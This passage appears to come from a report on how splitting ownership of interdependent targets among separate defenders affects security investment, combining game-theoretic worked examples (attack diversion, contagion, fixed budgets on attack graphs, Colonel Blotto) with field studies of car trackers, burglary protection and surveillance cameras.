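Lou and colleagues also examined which targets the defenders protect, comparing each target's coverage with its *closeness centrality*, which is higher when fewer links separate it from all the others. They used ten instances of each network with four targets per defender. When spread was weak, the more central targets in the artificial networks had more protection. When spread was strong, this relationship largely disappeared, probably because damage from a poorly connected target soon reaches a well-connected neighbour, so it matters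 less where the breach occurs.

In the power networks the relationship persisted at *p* = 0.7. Lou and colleagues attribute this to the chains. They write that the target joining a chain to the rest of the network bears most of the cost of defence because a cascade would have to pass through it to reach the chain. But in their model a guard on the joining target does not stop damage that arrives from elsewhere. A simpler explanation is that a breach at the joining target can spread in both directions, so it does more damage than a breach further along the chain. The attacker therefore prefers that target, and its owner needs to give it more coverage than the others to make the attacker choose another.

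### Why the middle might be worst

Lou and colleagues attribute the reversal to the position of the important targets. When a defender has several targets, protecting one may send the attacker to another of its own, a problem that the owner of a single target does not have. Sending the attacker to a neighbour's target may not help either, because the damage can spread back. The targets that most need protection are central ones that lie between different defenders' areas, and each defender finds it not worthwhile to protect its share of them. This effect weakens as the number of defenders grows.

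The explanation relies on the targets having different positions. Solving the same game by hand for a network of identical targets can test whether that matters. Suppose that a breach of any target destroys each of the others with probability *P*, that each target is worth *v*, and that guarding one costs *c*. As in the simulations, the attacker can choose any target at no cost.

A defender with *k* targets that dismisses all its guards saves *kc*. The attacker then strikes one of its targets, and it expects to lose *v*(1 + (*k* − 1)*P*). It therefore keeps its guards if

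*c* ≤ *v* × (*P* + (1 − *P*)/*k*).

A single owner of the whole system follows the same rule with *m* in place of *k*. The right side falls as *k* rises, so if protection is cheap enough for the single owner, it is cheap enough for every smaller owner. As long as *P* is below 1, each defender also gains by raising its coverage slightly above the others', so coverage rises until every target is fully protected. Every equal split therefore leads to full protection whenever that is best for the system.

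With 64 targets, *v* = 10 and *c* = 1, full protection is best for any *P* above about 0.09. Beyond that point the defenders do not under-invest, however many there are, so constant prices and a precise attacker cannot explain the reversal by themselves. The closeness of each owner's targets to one another cannot explain it either. If damage reaches an owner's other targets more easily than it reaches the neighbours', the owner has more to lose from an attack on its own area, so full protection is easier to sustain.

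In a symmetric network, the numerical tolerance would not make one split do worse than another. It could stop the race early, because the gain from diverting an attack becomes tiny as *P* approaches 1, but the race would stop at the same coverage for every split. A defender with half as many targets pays half as much to raise its coverage by a given amount, and it also gains half as much, because the attacker would have been half as likely to strike it.

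The remaining explanation is that the targets themselves differ, and a small example shows that this can be enough. Twelve targets form two groups, one of seven and one of five. Each target is worth 1 and costs 0.3 to guard. A breach destroys the target it hits and, with probability 0.9, each other target in the same group. It never reaches the other group, so the expected loss is 6.4 in the larger group and 4.6 in the smaller one. Guarding all twelve targets costs 3.6 and is the social optimum.

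An equal split between two owners, A and B, that cuts as few links as possible gives A the whole group of five and one target from the group of seven. B receives the other six.

If A guards all its targets, it pays 1.8. It is cheaper for A to leave its group of five unguarded and give its seventh-group target just under 0.28 coverage. The attacker then slightly prefers that target, since a breach there does more damage to the system. A loses only that one target, so its expected cost is 0.80, of which 0.08 is for guards. B expects to lose 3.9, because its six targets nearly always fall when A's does. All B can do is keep its own coverage high enough not to become the weakest point.

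| Owners | Coverage in the group of seven | Coverage in the group of five | Spent on guards | Expected loss | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 3.6 | 0 | 3.6 |
| 2 | 0.28 | 0 | 0.6 | 4.6 | 5.2 |
| 12 | 1 | 1 | 3.6 | 0 | 3.6 |

The outcome with two owners is only an approximate equilibrium, because A could save about another 0.07 by raising coverage slightly on all six of its targets. That would push the attack onto B, and B would then respond. The two would compete over a narrow range of coverage, and total cost would stay above 5.

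With twelve owners, each has only one target, so none can steer the attacker towards another of its own targets. The owner of A's exposed target therefore pays 0.3 to avoid a loss of 1, and every other owner does the same. Six owners with two targets each also protect everything. Two large owners do worse because one of them can steer the attacker towards the target it minds losing least, which happens to be the one whose loss harms the other owner most.

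This supports Lou and colleagues' view that the problem comes from important targets at the boundary between owners. It also shows that the boundary target is left unprotected partly because this keeps the attacker away from the owner's other targets. The outcome depends heavily on where the boundary falls, since both owners would protect everything if A owned the whole group of seven and B the group of five.

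The example does not prove that the same mechanism produced the curves in the simulations. It fits their grid especially poorly, because if four owners each hold one quarter, the quarters are mirror images and no owner has an unusual target to sacrifice. Yet a grid with *p* = 0.4 and four defenders is one of the illustrations of under-investment. The most important targets may lie where the quarters meet, so that a breach harms a neighbour nearly as much as the owner. Nobody would then gain much by diverting the attack, and a state with little protection would have a small *ε*. The search might settle on that state even if a better-protected one were nearly as stable.

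### Is complete splitting good, or only lucky?

One defender per target can give near-optimal results even though each defender considers only its own target. In the example with twelve owners, each protects its target only because it wants the attacker to go elsewhere. If the attack were random, each target's chance of being struck would be one in twelve. A guard would then save its owner about 0.08 and cost 0.3, so nobody would buy protection, and the expected loss would be 5.65.

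The error from attack diversion therefore offsets the error from neglecting the contagion spillover. A similar coincidence occurred in De Witte's symmetric model when a precise attacker faced twelve defenders and spillovers were large.

In the example, the cancellation occurs only because guards are cheap. If a guard costs 0.9 instead of 0.3, the best policy is to give the group of seven coverage of 0.28 and leave the group of five unguarded, at a total cost of 6.4. The twelve owners still guard every target, because a guard costs less than the target is worth. They pay 10.8 in total, so the price of anarchy is 1.7.

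In the simulations, a grid with 64 owners has full protection at weak spread, when the optimum is none. At strong spread, the optimum is high and 64 owners come close to it. The simplest reading is that owners of single targets always protect heavily, and that stronger interdependence raises the optimum to a similar level. This would also explain why the type of network makes little difference when spread is strong.

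A government that broke up a few large operators into many small ones therefore could not count on the improvement shown in the curves. That improvement would depend on the attacker being precise, protection being cheap compared with the value of a single target, and spread being strong enough to justify heavy protection almost everywhere.

### How firm the result is

No theorem supports the reversal. It comes from approximate equilibria, and without knowing *ε* we can't tell how much a defender could have gained by acting differently. This matters most in the middle of the range, because defenders with many targets are the most tempted to give up protection. There may also be several equilibria when spread is strong, as in Kunreuther and Heal's airline model. A search that keeps the smallest *ε* may then pick a badly or well-protected state for reasons that have little to do with what real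 owners would do.

All the artificial networks had 64 targets, so the number of defenders at which under-investment is worst might change with the size of the system. Under-investment could depend on the number of defenders, the number of targets each one has, or whether the boundaries happen to cut through closely connected groups. Lou and colleagues present their results as curves and give few numbers, so readers cannot calculate a price of anarchy from the text. The model also has only one attack, and all the damage follows from a single breach. An attacker who could strike several targets would leave defenders less room to divert the attack.

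Average coverage is an imperfect measure of investment here. In the example with two owners, average coverage is 0.16, but all of it is in the larger group. Two systems with the same average could have very different losses if only one protected its central targets. The welfare curves capture this difference and also show the reversal, so the reversal is not just a product of averaging.

Nobody appears to have published a replication of the reversal by December 2026. The 2017 journal version by Lou and colleagues has 44 citations in Scopus, but researchers who build on it have generally asked different questions. *Individual Security and Network Design with Malicious Nodes* (2018) describes research on several defenders as focused on computing equilibria and measuring the inefficiency of separate decisions, and itself concerns the design of networks in which some members are hostile. *Decentralization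 and Security in Dynamic Traffic Light Control* (Lou and Vorobeychik, 2016) uses game theory and simulation to extend the general question to road networks whose traffic lights belong to several municipalities, but it does not repeat the experiment.

The closest evidence on boundaries between owners comes from *Morshed* (2020), in which Abdallah and colleagues present a technique for guiding people towards better security investments. In one test, two defenders each protected part of an industrial control system, and the researchers varied the number of links between the two parts. Total losses were 462 per cent higher with the most links than with only two, even when both defenders judged risks correctly. This fits the idea that connections across a boundary are dangerous, but extra links also give an attacker more routes through the system. Those routes would raise losses even under a single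 owner, so the figure does not isolate the effect of divided ownership.

*Optimal Welfare in Noncooperative Network Formation under Attack* (2025) studies a complete split, in which each participant controls one node and chooses both its protection and its links. In large networks, the participants' total welfare after an attack is about what it would have been with no attacker. Completely separate decisions turn out well here too, although participants can also protect themselves by changing whom they connect to. Nobody in the model owns more than one node, so the paper cannot show whether a moderate split would do worse.

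## How the result depends on what the attacker knows and wants

The attacker in Lou and colleagues' simulations sees how well every target is protected, strikes exactly once whatever the defenders do, and wants to do as much damage as possible. Changing any of these assumptions can affect how much separate defenders invest, and sometimes whether they invest too much or too little. Field studies of car theft and burglary give some idea of which assumptions are realistic.

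### An attacker who sees the protection

The model by Bachrach and colleagues isolates the effect of visibility. Each of two defenders owns something worth 1. A defender that spends *s* on security stops a fraction *s*/(1 + *s*) of attacks, so spending 1 stops half and spending 2 stops two thirds. The attacker sees what both have spent and attacks the one that has spent less. A successful attack spreads to the other defender with probability *p*, but unlike in the simulations of Lou and colleagues, it must then get past that defender's protection too.

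Bachrach and colleagues assume that the attacker can see protection. They argue that defenders set their security as long-term policy, and that an intruder can test it quickly and cheaply with off-the-shelf software.

As with unconnected targets, the defenders choose their spending at random in equilibrium, and the race uses up all the benefit of protection. Each defender's spending and expected loss add up to 1 on average, whatever the value of *p*.

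The table applies their formulas to several values of *p*. It also covers random attacks, in which protection does not affect where they land.

| Spread probability (*p*) | Average spending per defender, attacker sees protection | Spending per defender, random attack | Optimal spending per defender | Price of anarchy, attacker sees protection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.67 | 0 | 0 | 2.00 |
| 0.5 | 0.53 | 0 | 0 | 1.33 |
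| 0.75 | 0.43 | 0 | 0.09 | 1.16 |
| 0.9 | 0.34 | 0 | 0.14 | 1.08 |

Against an attacker who can see each defender's protection, the defenders spend too much at every value of *p* in the table. They spend less as *p* rises, because an attack on the neighbour is then more likely to reach them too. Against a random attack they spend nothing, which is right when *p* is 0.5 or less and too little when it is higher. This underspending raises total cost by less than 3 per cent even at *p* = 0.9.

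De Witte and colleagues find a turning point beyond which defenders protect too little, while Bachrach and colleagues find none for any *p* below 1. The two results are compatible because the turning point in de Witte and colleagues' formula moves towards total exposure as the targeting cost falls to zero, and the attacker in Bachrach and colleagues' model can choose a victim at no cost. If *p* is exactly 1, that model also has an equilibrium in which nobody buys protection, although defenders would be best off if each spent about 0.17.

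Each defender spends more when there are more defenders. If attacks don't spread between defenders, two defenders spend 0.67 each on average and ten spend 0.94 each. The ten bear a total cost of 10, whereas with no protection they would lose only 1 in total.

The race can occur even when defenders have only a few security levels to choose from. In another example, each defender can choose only level 0, 1 or 2, and a successful attack always spreads. If each level costs 0.2, both defenders choose level 2, although both would be better off at level 1. If each level costs 0.55, level 1 is still best for both, but there is also an equilibrium in which neither buys any protection. So when attacks always spread and protection is expensive, defenders can end up under-protected even if the attacker observes their security perfectly.

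### An attacker who can stay away

Real attackers spend time and money and risk arrest, so they may prefer not to attack. The following calculation, done for this report, adds an attack cost *r* to the baseline model of unconnected targets and lets the attacker choose not to attack.

Suppose that a successful attack gains the attacker *v*, the same amount that the owner loses. Attacking a target with coverage *q* brings in (1 − *q*) × *v* on average, so it is worthwhile only if that exceeds *r*. The attacker gives up once every target has coverage of

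*q* = 1 − *r*/*v*.

Below the level of coverage that deters the attacker, defenders still try to outdo each other to divert the attack. Once they all reach that level, there is no attack to divert, so none of them adds more. None of them cuts back either, because a defender with less coverage would become the only target worth attacking.

With ten defenders, *v* = 5 and *c* = 1, the race without an attack cost ends with every target fully guarded, at a total cost of 10. If an attack costs 2, the race ends with coverage of 0.6 and a total cost of 6, and no attack takes place. In both cases the optimum is to buy no guards and lose 5, so the price of anarchy falls from 2 to 1.2.

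A single owner would choose deterrence if *nc*(1 − *r*/*v*) is no more than *v*, which here means up to eight targets. Separate owners would make the same choice, so splitting the decisions wastes nothing. Without the attack cost, this is true only up to five targets.

The attack cost also makes an exact equilibrium possible with fewer, larger defenders. In the earlier system of 64 unconnected targets, with *v* = 10 and *c* = 1, an exact equilibrium required eight defenders, who guarded everything at a total cost of 64. If an attack costs 5, four defenders are enough. Each spends 8 to cover its 16 targets at 0.5, which is less than the 10 it would lose by giving up. Total cost stays at 32 as more defenders are added, so the price of anarchy never exceeds 3.2, compared with 6.4 before. Two defenders would still have no exact equilibrium, because deterrence would cost each of them 16, more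 than the 10 it would lose by giving up.

Shavell notes something similar for burglary: if thieves observe precautions perfectly, the only possible equilibrium is one without theft. But in Shavell's main model, thieves observe precautions imperfectly, so extra precautions lower a household's risk without removing it. Households protect too much if extra precautions lower a household's risk more when it takes them alone than when everyone does. In Shavell's example, one household's window bars might almost certainly send a thief elsewhere, while bars on every house would only halve the number of thefts, so households buy too many bars. If thieves can barely tell houses apart but are easily discouraged, households buy too few.

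An attacker's gain can also differ from the owner's loss. If a target is worth 5 to its owner but 3 to the attacker, and an attack still costs 2, coverage of one third is enough to deter the attack. Ten defenders would pay 3.33 in total, less than the 5 they would lose without protection, so the race would take them to the optimum.

The opposite problem arises when one breach pays far more than it costs. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability* (Nagaraj and Lee, 2026) considers fleets of AI agents (systems that take actions on their own) that share an underlying model. One flaw in the model could expose the whole fleet, so the attacker's prize may grow with the number of agents while the cost of an attack stays the same. In the formula above, raising the prize from 5 to 50 raises the coverage needed for deterrence from 0.6 to 0.96.

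Nagaraj and Lee also find that if an attacker's total effort is fixed, better detection shifts that effort towards irreversible harm. Defence can therefore divert attackers to other kinds of attack as well as to other victims, and a single owner of the whole fleet would still face diversion between kinds of attack.

### An attacker who has to guess

*Interdependent Defense Games* (Chan, Ceyko and Ortiz, 2012) adds an attacker to Kunreuther and Heal's airline model. Each defender decides whether to protect its target. The attacker decides at the same time which target to strike, if any, so it has to guess which ones are protected. Chan and colleagues solve the game exactly when there is at most one attack and protection does not stop damage spreading from other defenders' targets.

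The attacker and the defenders all have to randomise. If all the defenders always guarded their targets, the attacker would stay away and the guards would be wasted money. If a target were sure to be attacked, its owner would guard it and the attacker would choose another. With *v* = 5, *c* = 1 and *r* = 2, the attacker strikes each target with probability *c*/*v* = 0.2, which makes its owner indifferent between guarding it and not. The owner guards it with probability 1 − *r*/*v* = 0.6, which makes the attacker indifferent between striking and staying away.

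This works only if the attack probabilities add up to no more than 1, which limits it to at most five targets. With more targets of equal value, the attacker cannot threaten all of them enough to make guards worthwhile, so nobody buys any. The table compares this outcome with the earlier ones.

| Attacker | Coverage, 4 defenders | Total cost, 4 defenders | Coverage, 10 defenders | Total cost, 10 defenders |
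|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sees protection, attacks at no cost | 1 | 4 | 1 | 10 |
| Sees protection, pays 2 to attack | 0.6 | 2.4 | 0.6 | 6 |
| Cannot see protection, pays 2 to attack | 0.6 | 4 | 0 | 5 |

Four defenders choose the same coverage whether or not an attacker who pays 2 can see it. But an attacker who cannot see the coverage strikes four times in five, which raises the total cost from 2.4 to 4. Ten defenders are better off if the attacker cannot see their coverage, because they then have no reason to race each other to add more.

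Chan and colleagues do not compute a social optimum, but one can compare their equilibrium with what a single owner would do. If the attacker cannot see protection, guarding one target does not send the attack to another. If the attack also cannot spread between targets, a single owner of all the targets would protect them exactly as separate owners do.

When attacks can spread, defenders again invest too little, though the attacker's preferences partly offset this. An attacker who wants to do as much damage as possible prefers targets whose loss would harm others, so the owners of those targets guard them more often. If a breach costs the owner 5 and everybody else another 5, the owner guards the target with probability 0.8 instead of 0.6, even though it doesn't care about the others' losses. Chan and colleagues call this an implicit form of cooperation.

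When there are too many targets, separate owners buy no protection. With eight targets, each owner would need a one-in-five chance of attack to justify a guard, and the attacker cannot make an attack that likely on all eight. The targets stay unguarded, and the attack costs 10. A single owner of all eight would count the whole loss of 10, so a one-in-ten chance would be enough to justify a guard. It would guard each target with probability 0.8, and its total cost would be 8.

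Chan and colleagues also ran the game on a map of the internet with 27,106 connected networks, where protection also blocked most of the damage arriving from others. When every network faced the same costs and losses, protection cost about a thousandth of the loss it could prevent, yet no network bought any in the equilibria they found. A likely reason is that a single attack can give only about a thousand networks a one-in-a-thousand chance of being attacked. When costs and losses varied between networks, some did invest.

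### Hidden car trackers in American cities

Lojack is a hidden radio transmitter that police can switch on remotely after a car is stolen. In the United States, nothing on the outside of a car showed whether it had one, so thieves could not avoid cars with Lojack and steal others instead. It could still make stealing any car riskier.

Ayres and Levitt (1998), in *Measuring Positive Externalities from Unobservable Victim Precaution*, estimated the size of this effect. Lojack, a car tracker, started in Massachusetts in 1986 and had reached 12 markets by the end of 1994, so they could compare places with and without it over time. According to *Lojack*, a set of lecture slides on the study, the data covered 57 cities with more than 250,000 people from 1981 to 1994, and only about 2 per cent of cars had a tracker five years after Lojack arrived in an area.

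Car theft fell sharply where the Lojack car tracker was available, while rates of other crimes hardly changed. NBER's *Lojack Benefits All Car Owners in its Area* (1997) estimates that every three trackers in a central city prevented one theft a year. The owner of a tracker received less than a tenth of the benefit, and the rest went to other people whose cars thieves did not steal. In high-crime areas, the benefit to society of an additional tracker was up to fifteen times its cost. Owners acting alone would therefore buy far too few trackers.

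Such a small share of cars with trackers could matter because professional thieves, and the workshops that strip cars for parts, handle many cars. In an example from the lecture slides, a workshop takes in 50 cars a year. If 3 per cent of cars carry a tracker, there is a 78 per cent chance that at least one of the 50 has one, which could lead the police to the workshop. In Los Angeles, Lojack led to the break-up of 53 such workshops.

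The estimate is probably less certain than the ratio of fifteen to one suggests. Cities with Lojack had about one and a half times as many car thefts per person as the average city in the data. High rates often fall on their own, and crime was changing rapidly in those years, so the estimate may include some decline that the tracker didn't cause.

### The same tracker when thieves knew where it was

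In Mexico, the same device affected other people differently. Ford had an exclusive agreement to install it free in certain models sold in four states, and its distributors advertised which models had it. Thieves could not see the tracker but could recognise the models.

*Deterrence and Geographical Externalities in Auto Theft* (Gonzalez-Navarro, 2013) uses insurers' reports of individual thefts from 1999 to 2004 to compare theft rates for each model and state before and after the tracker arrived, allowing for each state's trend. Every buyer of a given model paid the same price nationwide and could not opt in or out of the tracker, so the effect is unlikely to come from cautious drivers choosing trackers.

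Thefts of protected cars fell by 48 per cent, from about 247 to 128 a year. In states without the programme, thefts of the same models rose from 42 to about 64 a year, so roughly a fifth of the prevented thefts had moved elsewhere. The increase was concentrated in states within about 320 kilometres, where the risk of theft for those models more than doubled.

Gonzalez-Navarro found no clear increase in thefts of other models and attributes this to what the thieves wanted. If they steal cars for parts, they would do better to replace a protected minivan with an identical one in another state than with a different car on the same street. Owners then compete to avoid theft only with owners of similar cars.

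The total displacement could still be larger than a fifth. If all the remaining 97 prevented thefts had moved to other models in the four states, thefts of those models would have risen by only 2.5 per cent, too small a rise to detect given the margin of error. An earlier version of the paper, Gonzalez-Navarro (2008), *Deterrence and Displacement in Auto Theft*, concluded that thefts in neighbouring states replaced most of those prevented. On the published figures, though, most of the protection was a real gain to car owners as a whole, whereas in the baseline model none of it would have been.

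After the first year, only 60 per cent of owners paid to continue the service, and thieves could not tell which ones had. Theft risk was still 44 per cent lower in the second year, compared with 51 per cent lower in the first. When protection is hidden, protecting a fairly small share of targets may therefore deter attackers nearly as well as protecting all of them, and a central planner could save money by protecting only some.

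### Households and burglars

Ford paid for the Mexican trackers, so the study measures how protection affects others but not how owners respond to one another. *Crime protection investment spillovers* (Amodio, 2019) studies that response among households in Buenos Aires. Neighbours may buy alarms at the same time because burglaries have increased in their street, rather than in response to one another. To separate the two causes, Amodio used cases in which neighbours had heard about crimes against friends, relatives or others that happened farther away. Such news makes the neighbours more likely to invest but should not directly affect the household next door.

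Neighbours' alarms and cameras made a household significantly more likely to buy the same equipment, as one would expect if households were trying not to be the easiest target in the street. But an earlier version of the study, Amodio (2013), found no such effect for special door locks, bars or outdoor lighting. Bars are at least as visible to a burglar as an alarm, so the same motive should lead households to copy their neighbours' bars too. Households may instead have learned about newer equipment from their neighbours.

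Evidence from Canada is also consistent with a race among households to be better protected than their neighbours. Using a national survey, Decreuse, Mongrain and Van Ypersele (2015, *Property crime and private protection allocation within cities*) found that households protect themselves more when their neighbourhood is better protected, richer or has more crime. In their model, burglars search harder for the least protected house where the houses contain more, so households in rich neighbourhoods compete hardest on protection and drive burglars towards poorer neighbourhoods. A survey like this cannot by itself rule out that neighbours have similar protection because they are alike in other ways.

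Two studies of protection that owners did not choose for themselves found little sign that it moved crime elsewhere. From 1999, Dutch law required burglary-proof windows and doors in all new homes. Van Ours and Vollaard, in *Does Regulation of Built-in Security Reduce Crime?*, found that this lowered the yearly burglary rate in new homes from 1.1 to 0.8 per cent. Burglars also seemed to avoid older, less protected homes right beside the new ones, though it is unclear whether older homes overall benefited. Gómez, Mejía and Tobón (2019), in *The Deterrent Effect of Surveillance Cameras on Crime*, found that public street cameras in Medellín reduced crime without moving it to nearby places.

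Together, these studies suggest that thieves and burglars can be deterred, and that diversion is usually partial. But car thieves and burglars have to travel, and each theft exposes them to arrest. A computer intruder can test thousands of organisations from one place at little expense or risk. Because this intruder can see clearly how well each one is protected and has a low attack cost, diversion may be much stronger than in the field studies, and the race between defenders may go further before it deters attackers.

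## Fixed budgets: when splitting misplaces defence instead of changing its amount

In the models so far, defenders buy as much protection as they want. Many security teams instead receive a fixed sum and spend all of it. If the defenders' budgets add up to the same total however many defenders there are, splitting a system among more of them changes where the money goes but not how much is spent, so any extra loss comes from spending it in the wrong places.

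### Routes through a network

*Optimal and Game-Theoretic Deployment of Security Investments in Interdependent Assets* (Hota, Clements and colleagues, 2016) describes a system as an *attack graph*, a map of the steps by which an intruder can move from one asset to the next. Each link is a step with some probability of success. Spending *x* on a link multiplies that probability by e⁻ˣ, so one unit cuts it to 37 per cent of its original value and two units cut it to 14 per cent. The defender assumes that an attacker will take the route to each asset that is most likely to succeed.

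Suppose an intruder has to break into firm 1's server to reach firm 2's. Each firm would lose 10 if its server were breached, an undefended step always succeeds, and the total defence budget is four units. A single owner would put all four on the first link, which protects both servers, and expect to lose 0.37. If each firm instead spends two units guarding its own entrance, the expected loss is 1.35 for firm 1 and 0.18 for firm 2. Together they expect to lose more than four times as much as the single owner, for the same spending.

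The only spillover in this model is contagion. Every asset faces an attack whatever happens elsewhere, so protecting one never diverts the attacker to another. Unlike in many of the earlier games, an exact equilibrium always exists, partly because a small change in spending cannot make the attacker switch targets, and partly because a defender gains nothing by giving up, since it cannot keep the money. Hota and colleagues prove existence by showing that each defender's loss is a convex function of its own spending, so each extra unit helps no more than the one before. They could not prove that defenders who take turns responding to one another will reach an equilibrium, but this happened in all their experiments.

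### Unequal budgets in two energy systems

The first case study is an industrial control system with two utilities. Each has a control network that runs remote terminal units, devices that operate equipment in the field. The utilities share a corporate network and a supplier, and an intruder can reach both utilities through either one. The loss is 16 for each terminal unit taken and 5 for each control network. Once an intruder takes a control network, no spending can keep them from taking all its terminal units.

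Hota and colleagues fixed the total budget at 20 for a system with three terminal units per utility and at 40 for one with 30 per utility, then varied the first utility's share from zero to half. The total loss was close to the optimum when the budgets were equal and higher when they were very unequal.

The study also compared individual defence, where a utility could protect only the links leading into its own assets, with joint defence, where it could spend money anywhere. Joint defence led to smaller losses, especially when the budgets were very unequal, because the richer utility protected parts of the poorer one's network. It did so out of self-interest, since an attacker could reach its own network through the poorer one's.

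In the second case study, an attacker tries to take over a solar generator and an electric vehicle charging station. Each device has its own defender, and both defenders suffer an additional loss if either device falls. The first defender received 25, 33, 40 or 45 per cent of the total budget. Hota and colleagues report that the inefficiency grew with the gap between the two budgets and with the total budget.

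They report these results as curves, but a simplified version shows their approximate size. Suppose one link leads to each device and the total budget is 6. *Behavioral and Game-Theoretic Security Investments in Interdependent Systems Modeled by Attack Graphs* (Abdallah, Naghizadeh and colleagues, 2020) studies the same scenario and sets the loss at 200 for the owner of a device that falls, plus 100 for each owner if either device falls. With those values, the total expected loss is as follows.

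| Poorer defender's share | Loss, each protects only its own device | Ratio to the optimum | Loss, either may protect both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 91 | 3.1 | 35 |
| 33% | 58 | 1.9 | 35 |
| 40% | 42 | 1.4 | 35 |
| 45% | 34 | 1.1 | 34 |
| 50% | 30 | 1 | 30 |

At a share of 25 per cent, the richer defender has 4.5 units and spends about 1.15 on the other defender's device. It stops there because its own device is then half as likely to fall as the other, and it loses an extra 200 if its own device falls, compared with 100 from the shared loss.

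When the poorer defender has a quarter of the money, the ratio also rises with the total budget, from 1.3 at a budget of 2 to 3.1 at a budget of 6. The extra loss falls only slightly, from 67 to 62, so the ratio grows mainly because a larger budget reduces the optimal loss.

Equal budgets work best here because the two devices are alike. For the two firms in a row, the best division gives firm 1 the whole budget. The result depends on whether the money belongs to the owners of the links that most need protection.

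### More links between the same two utilities

In *Morshed*, total losses in a version of the two-utility control system were 462 per cent higher at the highest level of interdependence than at the lowest. At the lowest level, two links joined the utilities' parts of the system. The highest level added links between their outer buffer networks, between their control networks, and from each control network to the other utility's three terminal units. The other settings stayed at their default values.

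The extra links would have raised a single owner's losses too. An owner with six units of defence can put three on each of two separate routes, which leaves the attacker a 5 per cent chance of success. With four routes, it can put only 1.5 on each, and the chance rises to 22 per cent.

### Defenders who misjudge probabilities

People tend to overestimate small probabilities and underestimate large ones. Abdallah and colleagues represent this with a standard formula in which a true probability *p* feels like exp(−(−ln *p*)^*α*). An *α* of 1 means accurate judgement, and lower values mean more distortion. If *α* is 0.6, a chance of 1 per cent feels like 8 per cent, and 95 per cent feels like 85 per cent. A little spending on an undefended link therefore seems to achieve more than it does, so defenders spread their money too widely.

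In one of their examples, every route to an asset has the same first link and the same last link, and between them the attacker takes one of two side routes with two links each. A defender with six units and accurate judgement puts them all on the first link, the last link or both. If *α* is 0.5, the defender puts two units on the first link, two on the last and half a unit on each of the four side links. The attacker passes only two of the side links, so it meets five units of defence instead of six, and its chance of success is 2.7 times as high.

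The experiment in *Morshed* suggests that this tendency is common. Its 145 student participants each divided 24 units of defence among the links of two small networks and were paid for successful defence. Only 27 per cent made the best choice in the first network, which had one critical link. In the second, 29 per cent spent nothing on a link that was not worth defending. On average, participants improved slightly over ten rounds. They defended alone, so the experiment does not show how several misjudging defenders would affect one another.

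Abdallah and colleagues prove that if the defenders have a total budget of *b*, the total loss in equilibrium is at most eᵇ times the optimum, or about 148 times for a budget of 5. This is because at worst the defenders lose everything, and even a planner who could place the whole budget on every route at once would reduce that loss only by a factor of eᵇ. The bound holds for any network, any number of defenders and any degree of misjudgement.

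They also show that the loss can come as close to this bound as one likes. Suppose ten defenders' assets stand in a row, the first worth 10 and the others one ninth each, and each defender has half a unit of defence. A planner would put all five units on the first link and expect to lose 0.07. If each defender guards its own entrance instead, the expected loss is about 6.2, or 83 times as much. Longer rows bring the ratio closer to 148.

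This bad outcome is an equilibrium even if everyone judges probabilities correctly. A unit on the first link protects the asset of a defender further down the row exactly as well as a unit at that defender's own entrance, so the defender has no reason to move the money. The optimum is also an equilibrium, because a defender that had already put money on the first link would have no reason to move it either. If defenders misjudge probabilities, with *α* below 1, they prefer the less protected link, and the bad outcome becomes the only equilibrium.

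The effect depends on the network. In the solar generator and charging station scenario with equal budgets, Abdallah and colleagues find that separate decisions cause almost no loss when judgement is accurate, but that the loss relative to the optimum grows as judgement worsens. In the control system in *Morshed*, going from accurate judgement to an *α* of 0.4 raised total loss by 6 per cent when the utilities had equal budgets, but by 25 per cent when one of them had only a fifth of the money. Joint defence reduced total loss by 25 per cent at an *α* of 0.4 and by 10 per cent at 0.8.

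Misjudgement can also reduce the total loss. In another example by Abdallah and colleagues, one defender has 5 units and a second, whose asset lies behind the first one's, has 20. If both judge correctly, the second spends its whole budget on the link into its own asset, and the total loss is 16.42. If the second misjudges, with an *α* of 0.6, it spends some of its budget on earlier links, which also protects the first defender, and the total loss falls to 1.13.

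### Two commanders with one goal

Splitting a budget can do harm even if the parties want the same thing. Paarporn, Chandan and colleagues (2021), in *The Division of Assets in Multiagent Systems*, study a team of two sub-commanders in a *Colonel Blotto* game, where two sides distribute their forces over several battlefields and the larger force wins each one. The sub-commanders cannot coordinate their random choices. Success is the average number of battlefield wins the team can guarantee against any enemy strategy.

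Suppose the team has 42 units, the enemy has 50 and there are two battlefields. The enemy has 8 more units than the team, so it can win both battlefields only if it guesses the team's allocation to within 8 units. A single commander would therefore choose at random, with equal odds, whether to send 0, 8, 16, 24, 32 or 40 units to the first battlefield, and would send the rest to the second. The enemy can then win both at most one time in six, so the team wins at least five sixths of a battlefield on average.

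Two sub-commanders can match this only if their independent choices add up to the same six totals with equal odds.

| Division of the 42 units | Units each sends to the first battlefield | Guaranteed average |
|---|---|---|
| 2 and 40 | 0; any of the six amounts | 5/6 |
| 5 and 37 | No suitable choice exists | Less than 5/6 |
| 8 and 34 | 0 or 8; 0, 16 or 32 | 5/6 |
| 16 and 26 | 0, 8 or 16; 0 or 24 | 5/6 |

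With 5 and 37 units, the weaker commander has too few to change the total by 8, and the stronger one has too few to reach 40 alone. A more equal division of 8 and 34 solves the problem. Paarporn and colleagues prove that, for a broad class of force sizes, performance can fall and then recover as the division becomes more equal. In a numerical example with 36 units against 50, a division into 15 and 21 did as well as a single commander and better than a division into 10 and 26. However, their search method gives only lower bounds on what each division can achieve.

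The result resembles the reversal in the simulated networks, where a moderate split could do worse than a complete one, but the cause is different. The network defenders count only their own losses, while the sub-commanders share one payoff and do worse than a single commander only because they cannot randomise together. There are also always two sub-commanders, and the game varies how unequal they are. A split can never beat central command in this game, because a single commander could copy anything the two do.

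Patrols can also protect less when they do not coordinate. If two patrols each choose one of three piers at random, each pier is guarded five times in nine. If they agree never to choose the same pier, each is guarded six times in nine. In *Defender (Mis)coordination in Security Games*, Jiang, Procaccia and colleagues (2013) cite the port of Boston as a real case in which defenders do not perfectly synchronise their random allocations. They find that the loss from miscoordination can be extremely high in the worst case and is smaller but still significant in simulations.

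### Misplaced money compared with the wrong amount

The ratios in this section are not directly comparable with the earlier prices of anarchy. Lou and Vorobeychik include the cost of guards in total cost, while Hota and colleagues and Abdallah and colleagues count only the losses from attacks, because the budget is fixed. Leaving out spending makes the optimal cost smaller and the ratio larger.

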